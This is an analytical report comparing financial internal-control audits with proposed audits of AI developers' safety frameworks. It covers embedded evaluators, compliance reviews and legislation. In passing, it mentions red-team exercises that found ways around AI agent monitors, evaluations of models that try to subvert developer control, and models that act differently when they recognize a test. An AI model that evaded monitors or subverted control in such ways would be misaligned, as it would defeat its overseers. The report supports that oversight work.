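Canadian managers must still evaluate internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) and publish their conclusions, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have done so. The regulators first proposed these requirements for all listed companies, in *Regulators Release Proposals on Harmonized Internal Control Reporting Requirements* (2006), but the final rule exempts many small ones.

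The European Union requires less than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Under the EU's Accounting Directive, a listed company must describe the main features of its internal control and risk management systems for financial reporting, but managers do not have to say whether the controls work. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is consistent with the accounts and meets the legal requirements. Separate EU audit rules require the auditor to report significant deficiencies privately to the audit committee. Member states can require more.

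### The United Kingdom's wider declaration

The construction and outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after it had published accounts with a clean audit opinion. Two official reviews followed, and in 2021 the British government consulted on stronger rules for internal control, partly inspired by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non-legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026), a paper from a British audit policy group, reports that the government dropped its plans for a law in January 2026.

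By then the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, had put one of the main proposals into the code. Boards already had to review their controls every year and report that they had done so. These reports were often poor. *Only one in 10 companies have 'good' internal controls reporting* (Hinks, 2024) notes that some companies did not mention internal controls at all.

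For fiscal years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, Provision 29 of the code asks the board to do three things in the annual report:

- describe how it monitored and reviewed the company's system of risk management and internal control;
- declare whether the material controls were effective at year-end;
- describe any material control that was not effective, and what the company is doing about it.

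Material controls include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. Under this rule, Wells Fargo's board would have had to consider the bank's controls over how staff opened accounts, and SolarWinds's board would have had to consider the company's cybersecurity controls, whether or not these counted as "accounting" controls.

The board decides which controls are material and does not have to list them. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says that most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50. PwC's *Provision 29* reports that the vast majority of the companies it speaks to group many checks into one control, such as a "framework" or a policy. The telecommunications company BT, for example, divides its risks into 13 categories and treats its whole framework for managing each category as a single material control. A board that does this has to decide how many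 of the underlying checks can fail before the control has failed. Boards could set different thresholds without investors knowing, because they do not have to publish the checks or the test results.

The auditor doesn't have to test these controls either. She reads the declaration and considers whether it materially conflicts with the accounts or with what she learned during her audit. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) adds that even a significant deficiency in the same area does not necessarily contradict a board's claim that its controls are effective. Boards may pay for outside assurance, but few seem to want it. EY's *Provision 29* (2026) examined more than 100 annual reports from the 350 largest listed companies. It found that 41% mentioned testing material controls and that none mentioned outsiders doing the testing. (EY also describes the review website Trustpilot as hiring outsiders to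 test its controls, so the true figure may be slightly above zero.)

The first compulsory declarations are due from mid-February 2027, so nobody knows yet how many boards will admit to a failure. In the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), 92 of 100 companies reported some preparation. EY found companies building up the teams that check the work of operating staff, so the preparation has probably already improved some controls.

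Enforcement is the weakest part of the British approach. Companies must follow the code or explain why they have not, and 39 of the 100 companies in the FRC's review departed from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance, but a company could also depart from Provision 29 if it explained why. If the regulator later finds an error that forces a restatement, the board does not have to revise its declaration. CPIA asks what would happen to directors who had vouched for their controls shortly before their company failed, and nobody has a clear answer. By contrast, the SEC punished executives at Magnum Hunter for how they had classified one control failure.

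### Comparing countries

The United States, Japan and South Korea all require an auditor to check internal control, so their results might show which version works best. About 2% of companies reported a material weakness in the first year of Japan's system, while almost 16% reported ineffective controls in the first year of US control audits.

This gap does not show that Japanese companies had better controls. Their managers examined only part of the business in detail, and they had four more years to prepare and could learn from American mistakes. Legal differences also matter, but their net effect is unclear. Investors sue companies far more often in the United States, which gives managers a reason to disclose a weakness before someone else finds it. But Rice and colleagues found that US companies that had disclosed weaknesses were sued more often after restating, so managers also have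 a reason not to disclose.

Lee reports in *Increase in Companies Receiving Adverse Opinions* that a similarly low 2.4% of companies received an adverse opinion in South Korea's first control audits. Only the largest companies needed an audit that year, and large companies tend to have fewer weaknesses in any country.

Comparing managers with auditors within each country avoids some of these problems. The accounting firm Samjong KPMG examined 87 Korean companies whose external auditors had not given a clean opinion on controls. Ji's *Korea Internal and External Audit Opinions 'Different Dreams'* says that managers at 84 of them had reported that their controls were sound, and that at 83 the audit committee or internal statutory auditor had agreed with management. The firm found no such disagreement between managers and external auditors at 146 US companies with adverse opinions.

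If Korean investors had relied on managers alone, they would have heard of problems at only three of the 87 companies. This is good evidence that auditors told them something new. It also suggests that managers and auditors in the United States agree partly because American managers have strong reasons to change their report once the auditor objects. But the 87 cases include reviews as well as audits. Samjong KPMG (2020) uses the Korean term that Ji's article translates as "adverse," and that term also covers cases in which the auditor could not reach a conclusion. In some of those cases, the managers may not have been hiding anything.

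The best test of adding an audit would follow the same companies before and after the change. South Korea's financial regulator commissioned a study of its reforms from the Korean Accounting Association. Asia Economy's *Occurrence of Embezzlement and Conclusion of 'No Significant Results'* reports that the study found no significant relationship between moving from a review to an audit and embezzlement. The quality of accounts improved only at companies with assets above 2 trillion won.

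The result on embezzlement is weak evidence against the audits, because large thefts are rare. If 1% of companies suffered one each year and the audits prevented half of them, 200 audited companies would have one theft a year instead of two, a difference that chance could easily hide. The result on accounts is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Audits may work better at large companies, which have the staff to act on the findings. Asia Economy's *Samil PwC "Strategy Needed to Strengthen Internal Audit Function Through External Agencies"* reports a Samil PwC analysis of 295 companies, in which 81% of those with assets above 500 billion won had a specialized internal audit team, compared with 27% of smaller ones. Alternatively, the large companies may have improved more because they had been under the new rule the longest.

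At about the same time, South Korea also introduced minimum audit hours and began assigning auditors to some companies. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that the study found minimal effects from all three reforms, and that companies complained about the cost of changing auditors so often. A new auditor knows less about a company's controls, so the forced changes may have hidden some of the benefit of the control audits.

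## What checks on AI developers' safety processes resemble a control audit?

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of these arrangements produces an opinion on whether the company's processes worked, as a control audit does. They are voluntary, and each evaluator at OpenAI covers a narrow subject. California and the European Union now require developers to follow safety rules that the developers write themselves, but neither requires an independent audit of whether they do.

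### Testing the model or checking the developer

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its models and applying safeguards against them. These risks typically include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025.

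Suppose an invented developer, Larch AI, promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model scores above a set threshold, Larch will add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a safety committee must approve the release. An outsider could test whether the model gives dangerous help, or she could check whether Larch tested the final version, whether the committee saw the results before it voted, and whether the filter runs in every product. The findings can differ, because a company that skipped every step may still produce a harmless model, just as a clerk who approves her own payments may make no mistakes.

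Only the check on Larch's own conduct resembles a Section 404 audit. Most outside work so far has tested models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 in areas such as deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Their results supplement the tests OpenAI runs under its own safety framework, but they don't show whether OpenAI followed that framework.

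Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a *compliance review*, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an *adequacy review*, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to reduce the risks. If Larch set its threshold so high that no model could reach it, Larch would pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. An auditor of financial controls has to check both, because she tests a control's design as well as its operation.

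The closest equivalent to an audit's test of a single control is an attempt to get around that control. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises test whether one control is well designed, but not whether staff follow the rest of the safety framework.

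### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Part of their job would be close to a compliance review, since they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

The arrangement began in October. A METR team now has employee-like access at Anthropic and will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

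METR's published work is mostly about risk rather than compliance. METR reviews sections of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, much as an auditor examines management's assessment. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

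Investors seldom get this useful information from a control audit, because managers usually change their report before the auditor can disagree in public. It is also less definite than an audit opinion. "Plausible" is a reasonable word for uncertain evidence, but under AS 2201 an auditor would have to decide whether the controls were effective.

Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Financial auditors publish even less of their evidence,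 but PCAOB inspectors can read their files, while no comparable body inspects METR's.

Gyges, writing before the METR team moved in, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. The point about authority is stronger, since a public company can dismiss its auditor but must have one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Money is less of a worry for METR, which reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

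Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Audit firms are also paid by the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that Congress reduced in 2002 but did not eliminate.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

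In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
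|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
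| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and later its monitoring | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behavior, and monitoring records | Public, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Public, but with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

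Transluce's work most resembles a control audit because it examines the quality of OpenAI's own checks. Transluce is also unusually open about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

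Transluce will use a published standard to describe the conditions it worked under. That standard does not specify how good a developer's tests must be, so Transluce has no framework like COSO for judging OpenAI.

Apollo's assessment starts from specific claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward subversion and that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed in September that evaluators verify or disprove developers' claims. The claims resemble the assertions a financial auditor tests, such as that a recorded sale took place. But most of the claims in Apollo's assessment concern what the models do, and a developer could break its own release rules without making any of them false.

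In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say OpenAI's program falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

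Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

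These restrictions would be a serious problem in a control audit. If Calder's managers chose which employees the auditor could question, she would probably have to decline to give an opinion. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has already agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

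Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, which is fair since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Checks inside the companies

Some developers have assigned someone inside the company to oversee their safety framework. Anthropic, for example, created the post of responsible scaling officer. The role resembles a compliance department, and its weakness is that the officer may be close to the decisions that need checking.

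Jonas Schuett, one of Homewood's co-authors, has argued since 2023 that developers also need an internal audit team. The team would assess whether the company's risk management works and report to the board rather than to the managers who run it. It could give directors more accurate information than managers do, and employees could take their concerns to it. But outsiders would still have little reason to trust its conclusions, since the company would employ the team and decide what to publish.

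### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making safety frameworks binding. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they use outside evaluators and how they make sure staff carry it out. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

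SB 53 does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California's rules therefore resemble US law between 1977 and 2002, which required companies to maintain accounting controls but did not require an auditor to report on them. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and reports to the state.

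The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further on self-assessment. Developers that sign it agree to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and to give the result to the EU's AI Office. This assessment is similar to management's report under Section 404(a), but investors and the public don't necessarily see it. Signatories also agree to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assurance. The code generally requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but they assess the model's risks and safeguards rather than give an opinion on the company's compliance.

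The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require licensed outside verifiers, which would bring developers closer to Section 404(b) than the California or New York law does. For now, the main national commitment is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

An AI company that goes public comes under Section 404, but only for its financial reporting. Its auditor would test whether it records customers' payments in the right period, not whether it tested a model before release. A safety failure would matter to the audit mainly through its financial effects, for example if the company had to estimate the cost of a lawsuit.

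Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Under current rules, a newly public company can omit both the management and auditor reports on internal controls until its second annual report. Anthropic has too much revenue to be an emerging growth company, so its auditor would have to give an opinion then. Under the SEC's proposed 60-month rule, Anthropic could go without that opinion for about five years, although its managers would still have to publish their own assessment.

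### A review of compliance with the framework

Homewood and colleagues propose that AI developers hire an outside party to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

Frameworks contain general promises, so the reviewer first needs something specific to test. One option in the proposal is to translate the framework into a list of controls and check each one. Suppose Larch promises to protect its models from theft. The reviewer could turn this into three controls: two people must approve every copy of a model, the software must record each copy, and a manager must review the access list every month. She could then select some copies and look for both approvals, as an auditor would at Calder's payments desk. Another option is to grade how mature each process is, which may suit work that is hard to reduce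 to yes-or-no checks.

The proposal sets out three versions of the review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in each subject |
| Evidence | Public documents and organization charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
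| Method | Uses the framework as written | A light list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Public disclosure | Only that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay to its plans | Delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

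The minimalist version would give the public almost no assurance, because a company could fail the review and still truthfully say it had been reviewed. The comprehensive version is much closer to a control audit, and is stricter in one respect, because an adverse opinion on ICFR does not by itself stop a company from doing anything.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They also recognize that reviews carry security risks. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies from 2000 to 2020, and the theft of an AI model could do more harm than the theft of financial records. They suggest recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in secure rooms.

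### Levels of assurance and an inspector of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and good industry practice. They would therefore assess whether those practices are adequate, as well as whether they comply with the rules.

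A control audit aims at a single level, reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more unpublished information and covers risks across the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
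- Level 3 would have auditors take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- Level 4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Not even a control audit reaches the standard of Level 4, because senior managers who collude can deceive a financial auditor.

Under the proposal, an audit's findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to a model. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. Policymakers would create a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. The government would approve its standards, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

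The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which might do such audits. The co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, but potential auditors have helped to shape the proposal, much as accounting firms helped to write COSO's criteria.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse." Companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. These gaps are a serious problem for anyone asked to certify that a model is safe, but less of an obstacle to checking whether Larch's committee saw the test results before approving the release.

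## Which parts of a control audit would work for AI safety processes?

An auditor could check whether an AI developer follows its safety rules in much the same way as she checks accounting controls, with only modest changes to how she gathers evidence. The criteria and the grading of violations are much harder to copy, because there is no agreement on how safe a model must be or how serious it is to break a safety rule.

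| Element | What carries over | What must change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | COSO's principles on oversight, responsibility and follow-up | Developers must turn vague promises into testable rules. | There is no accepted standard for how safe a model must be. |
| Scope and materiality | Working down from the worst outcomes to the controls that should stop them | Small projects and unreleased models can matter most. | Profit gives no measure of what matters. |
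| Testing | Inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance | The auditor checks every high-risk case and tries to defeat safeguards. | Small samples are hard to justify when one failure could be a disaster. |
| Grading | Judging what could have happened, not only what did | The auditor asks whether a dangerous model could run without safeguards. | She has no dollar threshold to apply. |
| Public report | An opinion that names every material weakness | It covers the whole period and leaves out details that would help attackers. | An opinion on the last day of the year says too little. |
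| Inspection of auditors | A public body that reads confidential audit files | Inspectors need AI expertise and must work faster. | Nothing in principle, but inspectors would lack agreed criteria too. |

### Criteria

AI developers have no accepted equivalent of COSO, but the bigger problem is that they have nothing like accounting principles. Much of COSO would apply to safety unchanged, since a developer also needs independent oversight and clear responsibilities. However, COSO doesn't cover which tests of a model are good enough.

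*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was 18%, and even a composite of the best practice on each criterion reached only 54%. The composite scored highest on risk governance (75%) and lowest on risk analysis and evaluation (39%). One explanation in the study is that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods for analyzing AI risks. The scores depend on the evaluators' criteria, so another group might have scored the same frameworks differently.

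Developers also change their rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability. A developer should learn from an incident, but if it can also relax a rule it is about to break, its criteria would not meet the SEC's requirement that they be free from bias. An auditor could partly solve this by judging each decision against the rules in force that day and reporting every later change.

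Some commitments are worded too vaguely for a company to violate them. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They suggest specifying the conditions that require the company to consult experts.

Auditors could start by checking whether developers keep their own promises, and judge later whether those promises are adequate. Brundage and colleagues object that this has limited value if a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system." They would have auditors apply industry best practice as well. That is a reasonable interim standard, but two auditors could disagree about what it is. US companies made a similar objection to control reports in 1988, and COSO published its criteria four years later, so the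 lack of agreed criteria for AI safety may not be permanent.

### Testing a safety review

Suppose Larch AI, the invented developer, promises to complete a safety review before any model moves from research to use by its own staff. (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar requirement.) Larch makes 40 such moves in a year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds two where the review came after the move.

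She first considers whether the review, done as designed, would keep a dangerous model away from staff. She finds out what the reviewers test, whether they test the version staff will use, and whether they can refuse a move. She also checks whether the software blocks access until they sign. If it doesn't, and any research manager can grant access, the control depends on managers remembering the rule, which is a weak design even if they remember it every time.

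To test whether the review process works in practice, the auditor compares when staff got access to each model with when the reviewers signed. She has to start from the access logs, because the reviewers' files would not include a model that staff got access to without any review. She could also repeat some of the reviewers' tests and compare the results.

Interviews may be less reliable at an AI company than at Calder Pumps, the invented manufacturer. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain if the company releases a model or rises in value. Private interviews and anonymous surveys would help.

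The auditor would also get less help from internal auditors than she does at Calder. Seven of the twelve developers in the 2025 study scored zero on involving internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found little evidence that anyone inside or outside the developers was providing assurance about their organizational controls.

From two late reviews in a sample of 25, the auditor can estimate that about three of all 40 were late and, with 90% confidence, that no more than six were. For a routine accounting control, an auditor might accept some failures because most missed checks do little harm. At Larch, one unreviewed model could matter more than the other 39 together. If only one of the 40 models was dangerous, a random sample of 25 would miss it 37.5% of the time. The auditor should therefore check all 40, which wouldn't take much longer.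 Sampling still makes sense for frequent, low-risk controls, such as daily checks of who has access to a building.

### How serious were the late reviews?

At Calder, the auditor would check whether the largest error that could get through exceeds materiality, which is $4 million. Larch has no equivalent figure. She could use the share of late reviews, which is 8% in her sample, but this gives a small experimental model the same weight as Larch's most powerful one. She could count the days that staff used each model before its review, but this would rank a month with a harmless model as worse than a day with a dangerous one.

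The best measure would combine the probability of harm with its severity, but nobody can estimate either very well. In its governance framework, OpenAI makes such estimates for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it describes its approach to harmful manipulation as at an early stage. These are the company's own estimates, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators differ substantially on what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk. A law could define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage, but the auditor would still have to judge how much a late review had raised the chance of one.

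She can still ask, as she would at Calder, what could have happened and whether another control would have limited the harm:

| What happened before the late review | Other safeguards | Reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten employees used a model weaker than one Larch had already reviewed, for one day. | Ordinary monitoring | Control deficiency |
| Two hundred employees used a model about as capable as the last one, for a week. | Staff investigated every monitoring alert the same day. | Significant deficiency |
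| Employees used Larch's most capable model for a week, with internet access. | None that Larch had tested on this model | Material weakness |
| The same, but the late review found no danger. | None that Larch had tested on this model | Material weakness |

Larch's good luck does not improve the grade in the last row. Some people would grade the second case higher or lower, and without an agreed threshold the auditor couldn't easily prove them wrong.

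### A candidate definition

The PCAOB's definition of a material weakness could be adapted for AI safety as follows:

> A material weakness in safety controls is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the developer will neither prevent a model capable of severe harm from running without the safeguards it needs nor detect the problem in time to avoid the harm.

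This covers models that staff use internally, models that customers use, and stolen models, which run without any of the developer's safeguards. The words "reasonable possibility" apply to the loss of safeguards, not to the disaster that might follow. If each unreviewed move carried a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, an accountant would probably call that remote, so a definition based on the disaster would find no material weakness. But a developer that took that risk 40 times in a year would have about a 4% chance of at least one disaster. The auditor can also judge whether safeguards could be missing much more reliably than it can estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

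The definition still needs outside standards for "severe harm" and "the safeguards it needs." If Larch set both, it could avoid a finding of material weakness by declaring its models harmless. Larch also doesn't know what a model can do until someone has reviewed it, so the auditor could treat an unreviewed model as dangerous if it is likely to be more capable than any model that has passed a review.

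### What the public would learn

An opinion that covers only the last day of the year is tolerable for accounts because Calder can correct them before publication. But Larch can't undo harm that a model caused in April by changing its software in October. A safety opinion should therefore cover the whole period, and Larch's two late reviews should count even if it has since fixed the problem.

The auditor would also have to publish less detail than she does about accounts. If she described a gap in Larch's defenses before Larch had closed it, she could help someone steal a model. She could give the full finding to the board and the government immediately and publish it after the repair. Homewood and colleagues suggest reducing bias by having the reviewer, rather than the company, write any public summary.

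AI developers currently decide, for the most part, what to disclose. Alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months. The reports are useful, but OpenAI wrote the rules for choosing the cases. If developers had to disclose every material weakness, as public companies do, someone other than the developers would need to define "material weakness".

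*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes copying the Act more fully, with personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. Certification may be the easiest part to copy. Larch's chief executive could certify that every model was reviewed before staff used it, and be liable if the statement was false, even if experts disagreed about what makes a model safe.

### Who would check the auditors?

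Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as an example for AI auditing, but also warn about its failures. They compare the reports that developers publish about their models to financial statements, and developers' safety and security measures to internal controls. They note that auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and conclude that AI audits should either explicitly exclude some kinds of deception from their scope or include unusually deep access and much more testing. They also point out that Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. An AI evaluator that also sold safety advice to developers would have a similar conflict of interest.

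*Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists ideas from public comments the agency collected on how to hold AI companies accountable. One is that public companies working on AI assess their internal controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment. Another is to create oversight boards like the PCAOB to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. The accounting firm PwC, which earns fees from the financial reporting system, told NTIA that financial reporting was the "gold standard." A rule for public companies would not cover privately held developers.

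An inspector that can read confidential files would be even more useful for AI than for accounting, because much of the evidence has to stay secret. Finding enough inspectors would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Inspectors would probably come from the same small group and might have to judge former colleagues. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its current assessors, but these are part of its own voluntary program.

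### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI developers would hire licensed verifiers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the act partly because public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, though they do choose and pay the auditor. Tech Policy Press warns that many AI assessors are small organizations that could easily become financially dependent on the developers they assess.

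AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Suppose Larch had to buy $1 billion of cover. Its insurer would want to know about the late reviews, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The insurer could charge Larch more until the software blocked unreviewed models. A verifier that Larch had hired might lose the contract for being equally strict.

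Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. Trout and Dattani work for a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The precedent is also imperfect, because Philadelphia had many fires for an insurer to learn from.

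*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main obstacles. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and many are writing AI exclusions into their policies. The private market also could not absorb a catastrophe that hit many customers at once, so CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents. This limits what insurance can do about the worst risks, because if Larch had $1 billion of cover, its insurer would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

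Insurance therefore seems better suited to moderate and fairly frequent harms. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that competition between verifiers also suits these harms better than catastrophic ones, for which it wants compulsory verification. Insurers would still need someone to examine Larch's controls, so they could pay for the audit instead of replacing it. Brundage and colleagues list this option alongside industry levies and funds run by regulators, but they recommend none of them yet because the evidence is so limited.

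### Where the analogy is weakest

A developer can't undo the theft of a model or a disaster the way a company can restate its accounts. Restatements are also common enough for researchers to check whether auditors' opinions on internal controls gave any warning of them. Testing opinions on AI safety processes the same way would require waiting for several catastrophes.

Near misses are a partial substitute. Brundage and colleagues point to industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where investigators treat small incidents as early warnings of large ones. The CSIS report proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's. An auditor could use such a database to check whether developers that received poor audit opinions later had more incidents. However, careful developers might look worse because they notice and report more.

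Models also change much faster than accounting systems. Larch moves a model to staff use about every nine days, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic audits of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of the rest. At Larch, a serious incident or a model more capable than all its previous ones could trigger a review.

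Another advantage of event-triggered reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues, is that employees would be on their best behavior just before a release, when it matters most. But developers would resist reviews that could delay a release, and problems could grow unnoticed between events. Larch would probably need both an annual audit and event-triggered reviews.

A developer can also follow its process perfectly and still have a safeguard that doesn't work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work for long periods. They found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before allowing limited use again. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had run its original tests would have found nothing wrong.

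The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, therefore argues for an independent "crash test" of AI products rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its commitments. Direct tests are necessary but not enough. A test before public release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use, and it can't show that the developer later released the same version. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses.

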